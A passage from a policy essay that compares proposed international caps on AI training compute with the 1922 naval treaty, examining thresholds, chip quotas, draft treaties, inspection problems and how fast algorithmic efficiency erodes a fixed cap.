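California and New York use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts the compute used to refine a model as well as that used in its initial training. Developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

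The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained the model mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their rated maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

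### The chip quotas of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Department of Commerce published compute quotas in export rules called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rules divided the world outside the United States into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Chips allowed, 2025 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | no national total |
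| Most other countries | India, Israel, Malta, Poland, Switzerland | about 50,000 H100s each |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | none |

The Department measured chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million, equivalent to 49,924 H100s. The measure put chips of different designs on a single scale, as standard displacement did for ships.

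The exemptions allowed more chips than the quota did. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the quota. A government could double its country's allowance by signing a security arrangement with the United States. A company that passed an American security review could install up to 320,000 H100s in one middle-group country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also build in middle-group countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries.

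Under the quotas, a middle-group country could still have trained a very large model. With 50,000 H100s running at the speed in the Commission's example, its training run could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks.

The United States was able to impose these limits without negotiating them because American companies design most AI chips, and American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The quotas were crude, with India and Malta receiving the same amount. The United States also set no total for itself, whereas Hughes began the 1921 negotiations by offering to scrap American ships. Such quotas work only as long as buyers cannot get chips from other suppliers.

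The Department of Commerce rescinded the chip-quota framework in May 2025, a few days before companies had to comply. The National Institute for Public Policy links the decision to a change of aims that Vice President J.D. Vance had announced in Paris three months earlier, when he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. One department could end the chip quotas with an announcement, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaties.

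### Miotti's treaty of 2023

The draft treaties would go further and cap training itself. In Miotti's version, states would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. The ban covers the development, possession and use of both military and civilian systems. States would therefore have had to switch off models already in service, which is the closest any AI proposal comes to Hughes's plan to scrap finished battleships. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly twenty times the limit by outside estimates.

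The regulated level would cover even small training runs. A single H100 at the speed in the Commission's example could pass 10²¹ FLOP in three and a half weeks, so a student with one rented chip might have to show that he had assessed his model's risks. Miotti also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, although developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A working treaty would need a rule for converting between operations of different precision. The naval powers had a similar problem when the British measured old ships in legend tons and everyone measured new ones in standard tons.

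States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the banned level, which Miotti expects them to lower as better methods let developers do more with less compute. Critics in Brussels complain that the EU's threshold covers too many models. A regulator who uses a threshold to identify unusual models has reason to raise it as large models become common, while supporters of a cap want to lower it.

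Miotti's proposal leaves most of the verification to later negotiations. Each state would report how many advanced chips it has and where large concentrations of them are. It would also test an emergency plan for halting a training run, and negotiate in good faith over an international agency and visits by independent investigators.

### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Aaron Scher wrote it with three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. The paper keeps the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but raises the lower threshold to 10²² FLOP. Below that, anyone could train a model without permission. Between the two thresholds, a developer would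 have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

The limit applies to either the number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers would therefore not reduce a developer's count, because each 8-bit operation would still count as one operation.

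A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would set the limit below what several developers had already used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The drafters cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below the largest existing units, since it made the powers scrap dozens of capital ships. Unlike the treaty, their agreement would leave existing models in use and restrict only their further training. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download, so no government could recall those.

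The institute's draft also uses the naval treaty as a precedent for its chip registration rules. It cites the inventories of capital ships that the powers exchanged in 1922 and their promise to report replacements, but mentions the treaty's table of named ships to be scrapped only in a footnote on the training limits. Under the draft, any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of these chips with their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and must update it every 90 days. A state must also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

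The three largest navies kept fifty capital ships between them under the treaty, few enough for a naval officer to know his rivals' ships by name. A chip register would have millions of entries, each for an object that one person can carry. The drafters write that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is politically possible, not that it will work.

Unlike the naval treaty, which did not restrict shipyards, the draft would also limit the capacity to build. Its governing council could cap yearly world production of AI chips, so that no state could stockpile them before withdrawing. For the same reason, every council member would have to approve sales of chip-making machines.

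The AI agreement's rules on leaving are far stricter than the naval treaty's. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superhuman AI, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures might restrain a small country, but they seem unlikely to restrain the United States or China, the two states whose departure would matter most, because both have nuclear weapons and would at first be the council's only members.

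Governments have so far discussed much less than this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU was backing a plan by Finland and Norway, with twenty other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

### Sixteen chips for a week

The drafters of the 2025 agreement had to decide how small a cluster inspectors should care about. They chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, after estimating how long such a cluster would need to reach each limit. The time depends on the number of chips, their rated speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed that they achieve in practice:

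time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilisation)

An H100 is rated at about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. The drafters assume the 8-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. That gives 990 trillion operations a second per chip and 1.58 × 10¹⁶ for all sixteen. At that speed, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach the lower level of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the slower speed in the Commission's example, they would take about 15 days and four years.

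The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, using the drafters' speed. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling. The last two columns give the drafters' views on how easily states could find each cluster and how soon they should have registered it.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Ease of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
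| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 70 megawatts | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | probably easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 70 kilowatts | possibly hard | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | hard | year 2 |

The timetable leaves a gap for small clusters. A cluster of 99 chips could complete a banned training run in about 118 days, but states would have up to two years to register clusters of that size. If the cluster went unnoticed for the full two years, its owner could complete six such runs. The articles of the agreement require every cluster to be registered within 120 days, but the longer timetable suggests that the drafters doubt states could meet that deadline.

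### What inspectors could see

Chip sales are the best place to start checking, because very few companies make the important parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Their sales records would show who bought most of the chips now in existence. Smuggling is the main gap in these records, and the drafters think smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

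A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it needs its own substation and heavy power lines and gives off enough heat to show up on satellite images. Aluminium smelters use a similar amount of electricity, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that they don't contain computers. Small clusters can't be detected this way, since sixteen H100s draw only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

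Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what they are being used for. The draft allows running a finished model, but the same chips can also train a new one. With current methods, chips training a model must exchange far more data with one another than chips that only answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the chips, which would let the owner run a model but not train one. They could also install cameras and measure power and network traffic.

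Records of chip use would allow a stronger check. The operator would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results. If an operator divided its records into equal pieces and falsified 1 per cent of them, inspectors who reran 300 pieces would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming that a rerun always exposes a false piece. The check would cover only registered chips, so it would not detect a cluster in an undeclared building.

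Several parts of this scheme are unproven. Nobody knows how reliably intelligence agencies could find a cluster of a few hundred chips that a government wanted to hide. Software that reported a chip's location would work only if the owner agreed to install it, and the institute concedes in its draft that a capable state could probably defeat the security of today's chips. Until engineers develop chips that could resist such a state, the plan depends on having people on site in data centres. The institute cites a 2024 estimate that this would take two to five years, and it had seen no significant progress since.

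The draft also forbids most research into more efficient training, and that ban would be even harder to check. About 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, and inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

The most serious weakness is political, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. The drafters expect both to use their own spies and satellites as well, and under this rule they might have little else to rely on in the cases that mattered most.

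### What inspection gives away

China and the United States would also have a legitimate reason to refuse monitoring. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that evidence that a state is complying often reveals its secrets too. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and how busy they are. From this the monitor could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which facilities do military work.

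Daley compares AI with two cases from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so states can count silos from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks inside may see a company's trade secrets. AI data centres are easy to see, as silos are, but like fermenters they can serve civilian or military purposes, and inspecting them may reveal trade secrets.

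Better monitoring tools also make spying easier, so they do not remove the problem. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival state that combined these reports with satellite images, hiring records and published research might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better AI might learn from the same data years later.

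Daley thinks that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive inspection. He draws on the nuclear test talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

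One proposal is to build the reporting into the hardware. A chip, or a device attached to it, could keep a record that its owner can't alter and use cryptography to prove a single claim, such as that no training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. With a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, inspectors would be able to confirm the claim without seeing the model, the training data or the methods.

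Daley makes this reply a condition of any workable agreement. He calls the condition "filterability". The parties must be able to separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that these protections would hold against a government trying to break them. Even with perfect cryptography, a chip can provide proof only about itself and can't show that its owner has no others. The proof also covers only what passes through the official channel, and satellites and spies would still collect information outside it.

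Daley assumes a milder agreement than the institute's, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring but could train what they liked. His objection is stronger against a cap, because a state that has given up its largest training runs has more to lose if a rival cheats and so will want more proof. But some inspections leak less than others. Counting the chips in a declared building reveals much less than reading the training code, which the institute's draft requires for every run above 10²² FLOP. Governments would probably accept a register of large clusters long before they let foreign inspectors read the code.

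### Why the naval powers managed without inspectors

The five powers of 1922 had much less trouble with secrecy because they asked one another for so little information. The notices they exchanged gave a new capital ship's size but not the thickness or arrangement of its armour, which its designers most wanted to hide. In Daley's terms, the treaty separated the proof of compliance from the secret quite well, but this also meant that Japan and Italy could declare false tonnages.

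The naval powers could tolerate that inaccuracy because hiding an entire battleship was close to impossible, so a country that cheated could only make a permitted ship somewhat heavier than allowed. A secret training run, however, could produce a forbidden model, and its owner could copy the file to any number of legally registered chips. If an AI agreement tolerated errors in its chip count as large as the naval errors of the 1930s, it would leave room for many such runs.

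Governments also had more time to respond to cheating on naval limits. Battleships took so long to build that a government that discovered a rival building an extra ship could start its own before the rival's was finished. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days. Under the institute's draft, a state accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Even if the council decided at once, the state could keep inspectors out for six days, half the length of the run.

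## How well does training compute stand for what an AI system can do?

Even a perfect inspection would show only how much compute a state had used, but governments worry about what the resulting model can do. Hughes's experts assured him in 1921 that battleship tonnage was a fair measure of naval strength. R Street argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" because nobody can count a model's parameters "in a way that correlates with capability".

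Training compute is a better measure of capability than parameter count because it also depends on how much text a developer uses. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months later, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The computer scientist Sara Hooker points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the smaller model easily outperforms the larger one. This is a good argument against limiting parameters, though few proposals would do that. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but it took only about five times as much compute, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Compute therefore still ranks the two models in the wrong order, but by a much smaller margin.

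### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, link training compute to danger in three steps. Models trained with more compute generally have a lower "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts its text. Models with a lower loss usually score higher on tests of ability. More capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more things and rely on them more. All three relationships are imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only to select models for closer study.

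Their practical arguments are stronger. A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an outsider can check the figure. Compute also tracks cost. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call an optimistic price, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold affects only rich developers. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test, but with a given set of methods, using less compute produces a weaker model.

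Hooker replies that the methods change. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. On a public leaderboard of language models, she found that a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. She also finds that none of the policies justifies choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number.

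A regulator who uses compute to choose which models to inspect will waste time on large models that are weak. These models matter less for a cap, whose purpose is to prevent dangerous models. A cap's success depends on the capability of the best model anyone can train below the limit.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected test results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted a curve to the near-best scores at each level of compute. They then checked whether curves fitted to older models still described newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising.

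These results support compute as a measure of what is possible, but they call for some caution. Scores can't rise much once good models approach a test's maximum, even if the models keep improving. Mathematics is also one of the abilities developers have worked hardest to improve after the main training run, so it may be a better guide to the future than the other tests.

### How fast a fixed cap would drift

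Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If better methods divide the compute needed by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ

Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves threefold each year, in five years a model with the same ability will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it will take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

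| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed after one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| After five years | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Time on 16 H100s after five years | 30 days | 23 hours |
| Years until it takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Years until it takes less than 10²² FLOP | 6.3 | 3.9 |

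The time on 16 chips is based on the speed assumed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring no permission below 10²². If those limits stayed fixed, a developer could lawfully match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model within about two years, and within four to six years anyone could do so without telling an inspector. The paper acknowledges that models trained at its limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

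The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute required, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as well, the cost of matching Heim and Koessler's $7 million run would fall to about $8,000 after five years.

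Warships also improved within their limits, but much more slowly. Designers took seventeen years to nearly triple the engine power of a 35,000-ton battleship. At the lower of the two rates, AI developers cut the compute they need to a third in one year.

A fixed cap would still hold back the most advanced models, because it would stop developers from adding compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 3,125.

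*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast AI systems would improve if training compute stopped growing. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, and the paper estimates that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year with training compute held constant. At those rates, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years under a cap and just under two without one.

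On this central estimate, a fixed cap would slow progress by almost half. But the range for constant compute is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the cap might remove four-fifths of the progress or hardly any.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers infer efficiency from test scores and training compute, much as economists treat growth that labour and capital don't explain as a gain in productivity. Ho and colleagues use this equation:

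capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much a system's score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

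| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's earlier study, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012 to 2023, main training run only | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | the models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, median | models from 2023 to 2025, including later refinement | 16 times | not given |
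| MIRI, weighted average | the same models | 60 times | not given |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result behind the first row, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The last two rows come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft agreement.

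Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Ho's earlier study stopped in 2023 and left out refinement after the main training run, which has since become a major source of progress. MIRI included this refinement and also looked at catch-up, meaning the least compute anyone had used to reach a level that earlier models had already passed. A developer copying a known result can use everything its rivals have published and sometimes train on their models' outputs, so catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier.

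The slope k matters just as much, because a low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain most of the observed progress. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold yearly gain from better methods, while Llama 2 gives 0.20 and a 4-fold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Each family had only four models.

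The highest figures can't continue for long. At 60 times a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.3 × 10¹⁶ in five years, which one H100 could do in about 13 seconds. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Any single rate that a treaty relied on would be a guess, but at least 3 times a year seems a reasonable planning assumption for the next year or two.

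### Would progress slow if large experiments were illegal?

A cap on compute might to some extent slow the discovery of better methods that would weaken it, because researchers need compute to find them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 methods used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per research team.

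The most important method on the list is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The experiments that introduced it in 2017 took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at the speed in the European Commission's example could perform in less than a day. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation to test because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some required many chips.

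Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. It also covers only methods used in models whose developers published the details. These omissions understate how much compute the research took. But researchers short of compute would use it more sparingly, and Barnett was testing a limit on a researcher's total computation. A cap on individual training runs would be looser, since a laboratory could run as many small experiments as it liked.

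*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a slowdown. The researchers investigated the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern improvements one by one from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. The rest seemed to depend on scale. A transformer beat the LSTM, an older design, by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and the researchers extrapolate to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

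The study can account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and training text another 3.7, which leaves only about 2.6 for everything else included. If future methods also need ever larger training runs to deliver their gains, a cap would slow the drift considerably. However, the study's largest models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models a treaty would cover, and its total left out better training data and refinement after the main run.

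*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. In this model, capability eventually stops growing if compute does. The paper also suggests that capability might keep growing under a long-lasting cap, because researchers who could not use large runs might develop methods that suit small ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

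A cap on training would probably slow research without stopping it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### What can take the place of training compute

Developers can also get more from a model without a longer main training run, which researchers call pre-training.

After pre-training, developers can refine a model on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the pre-training compute would. In 2024 it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A cap can count this compute, as the EU's AI Act says regulators should, but the total would not reflect how much the model improved. A developer who used 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training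 and 1 per cent more for post-training would have used 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a model that might perform like one pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the count, because many other companies refine the same model again and can't keep reporting it. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a margin instead.

Developers can also use more inference compute by letting the model work longer on each question or try many answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed by about a factor of 10. A developer below a cap on training compute could use more inference compute instead, but only up to a point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make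 good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

A cap on training compute can't count inference, because inference happens later and varies between users. A state would have to limit inference at the data centre, through something more like a quota. Barnett (2026) adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

Distillation gives a small model much of a larger one's ability for far less compute. *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Under that rule, the draft agreement's limit would stop anyone from training even a tiny model on the outputs of an existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could apply the rule to a developer's own models, but they would find it much harder to trace text that the developer had bought from a rival's service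 or collected from the web, which already contains a lot of AI writing.

A cap on training compute does not account for improvements in data quality. Hooker cites many studies in which researchers removed duplicates and poor material from the training text and got the same performance with less text. Cleaning a dataset takes some computation and considerable skill, but the FLOP total does not reflect the benefit.

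| Substitute | Could a cap count it? |
|---|---|
| Post-training | yes, but the compute understates the effect |
| Inference compute | no, it needs a separate limit on data centres |
| Distillation | yes, if inspectors know which model produced the data |
| Better data | no |

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 when it reasons at length. With the same methods, a gain of that size would take about 28 times the training compute.

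A training-compute cap set between the two models would have banned the weaker one and allowed GPT-5, the stronger one. Epoch expected this reversal to be temporary because OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and GPT-5's high score depends partly on inference compute. Still, the case shows that within half a year, a cap can fail to restrict the more capable of a single company's models, even if the company doesn't cheat.

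### Chips built to fit a limit

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. They already have a strong one, because compute is expensive. American restrictions on selling AI chips to China provide the best evidence of how a company behaves when a government limits one measured quantity.

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence for chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800, on the scale it later used for its 2025 quotas, and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so the company slowed the chip's connections to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing speed unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, which became the H800.

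| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed, gigabytes a second | Memory speed, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

Engineers could work around the H800's slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed its software to keep the chips busy while they waited for data. Barnett's 2025 paper lists 17 methods for V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself, although he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

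The Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed criterion and restricting any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, it also restricted weaker ones according to their score per square millimetre. A chip scoring at least 2,400 would usually need a licence, as would one scoring at least 1,600 with 3.2 points or more per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, or 2.9 per square millimetre.

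The second limit was more effective than the first. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H100. But the rules did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often determines how quickly a finished model can produce text, so the H20 was very good for inference even though it was poor for training. In April 2025 the Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. That summer, the Department agreed to grant licences.

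A January 2026 rule loosened the controls by letting officials consider licences case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips include the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score.

Nvidia designed chips up to each limit, as the navies did with their treaty cruisers, and improved whatever the rules did not measure. The limits still disadvantaged its customers somewhat, especially after 2023. The American government was able to rewrite its rules within about a year because it needed no other country's consent. The parties to a treaty on training compute would face the same kind of redesign but would respond much more slowly.

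### Keeping a limit up to date

One remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, the cap would have to be 32 times lower still. A schedule based on the wrong rate would soon either permit dangerous models or ban harmless ones, and a very low cap would be impossible to enforce. In a 2026 paper, Barnett says that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Lowering the cap would therefore work only for a limited time, perhaps several years.

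Regulators who use thresholds as filters will have many more models to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to catch a fixed percentage of each year's models. Heim and Koessler mention a similar one, set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. Either would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but neither would make sense as a cap, because the limit would rise whenever developers trained larger models.

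Hooker would also replace compute with an index of several measures. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider the number of parameters, the quality of the data and the number of users when it designates a model. But it is hard to agree on how to weight the measures. In 1929 American admirals tried to adjust tonnage for a ship's age and guns, and could not agree on the weights even among themselves. "Effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the methods, would be the most natural index for a cap. But someone would first have to measure that efficiency, and current estimates of its growth range from 3 to 60 times a year.

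Testing models directly would avoid the need for a proxy, but small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. He prefers experiments that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a trial of whether beginners get further with the model than without it.

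Testing also comes too late to replace a cap. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to other states that it has deleted every copy, and the largest publicly released models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tests would be more useful for setting the cap. Inspectors could test the best models trained just below it and lower the cap when those models came close to a dangerous ability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments can test models well, compute and cost may be the only workable measures. That paper is defending registration rules, where a mistake causes unnecessary paperwork. A cap needs more evidence because a mistaken one would stop useful research.

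All of these remedies require someone with the authority to change the number. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for the Commission to amend its threshold. The Commission can do this without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. In six months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one, so the procedure is quick enough. The Act is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better methods are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler read the law as aimed at the most advanced models of the day, which would mean raising the threshold as those models grow.

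An international body would find revision harder than the Commission does. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would at first make the decision, and lowering the cap would burden their own companies. If both had to agree to lower it, either could block a reduction by doing nothing, while better training methods made the systems allowed under the cap more capable. The negotiators could instead write annual reductions into the treaty and let the council suspend them only by agreement. A wrong guess about the rate of progress would then make the cap too strict more often than too loose, and both governments would have a reason to keep measuring that rate.

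## Would a state in second place accept a smaller share of compute?

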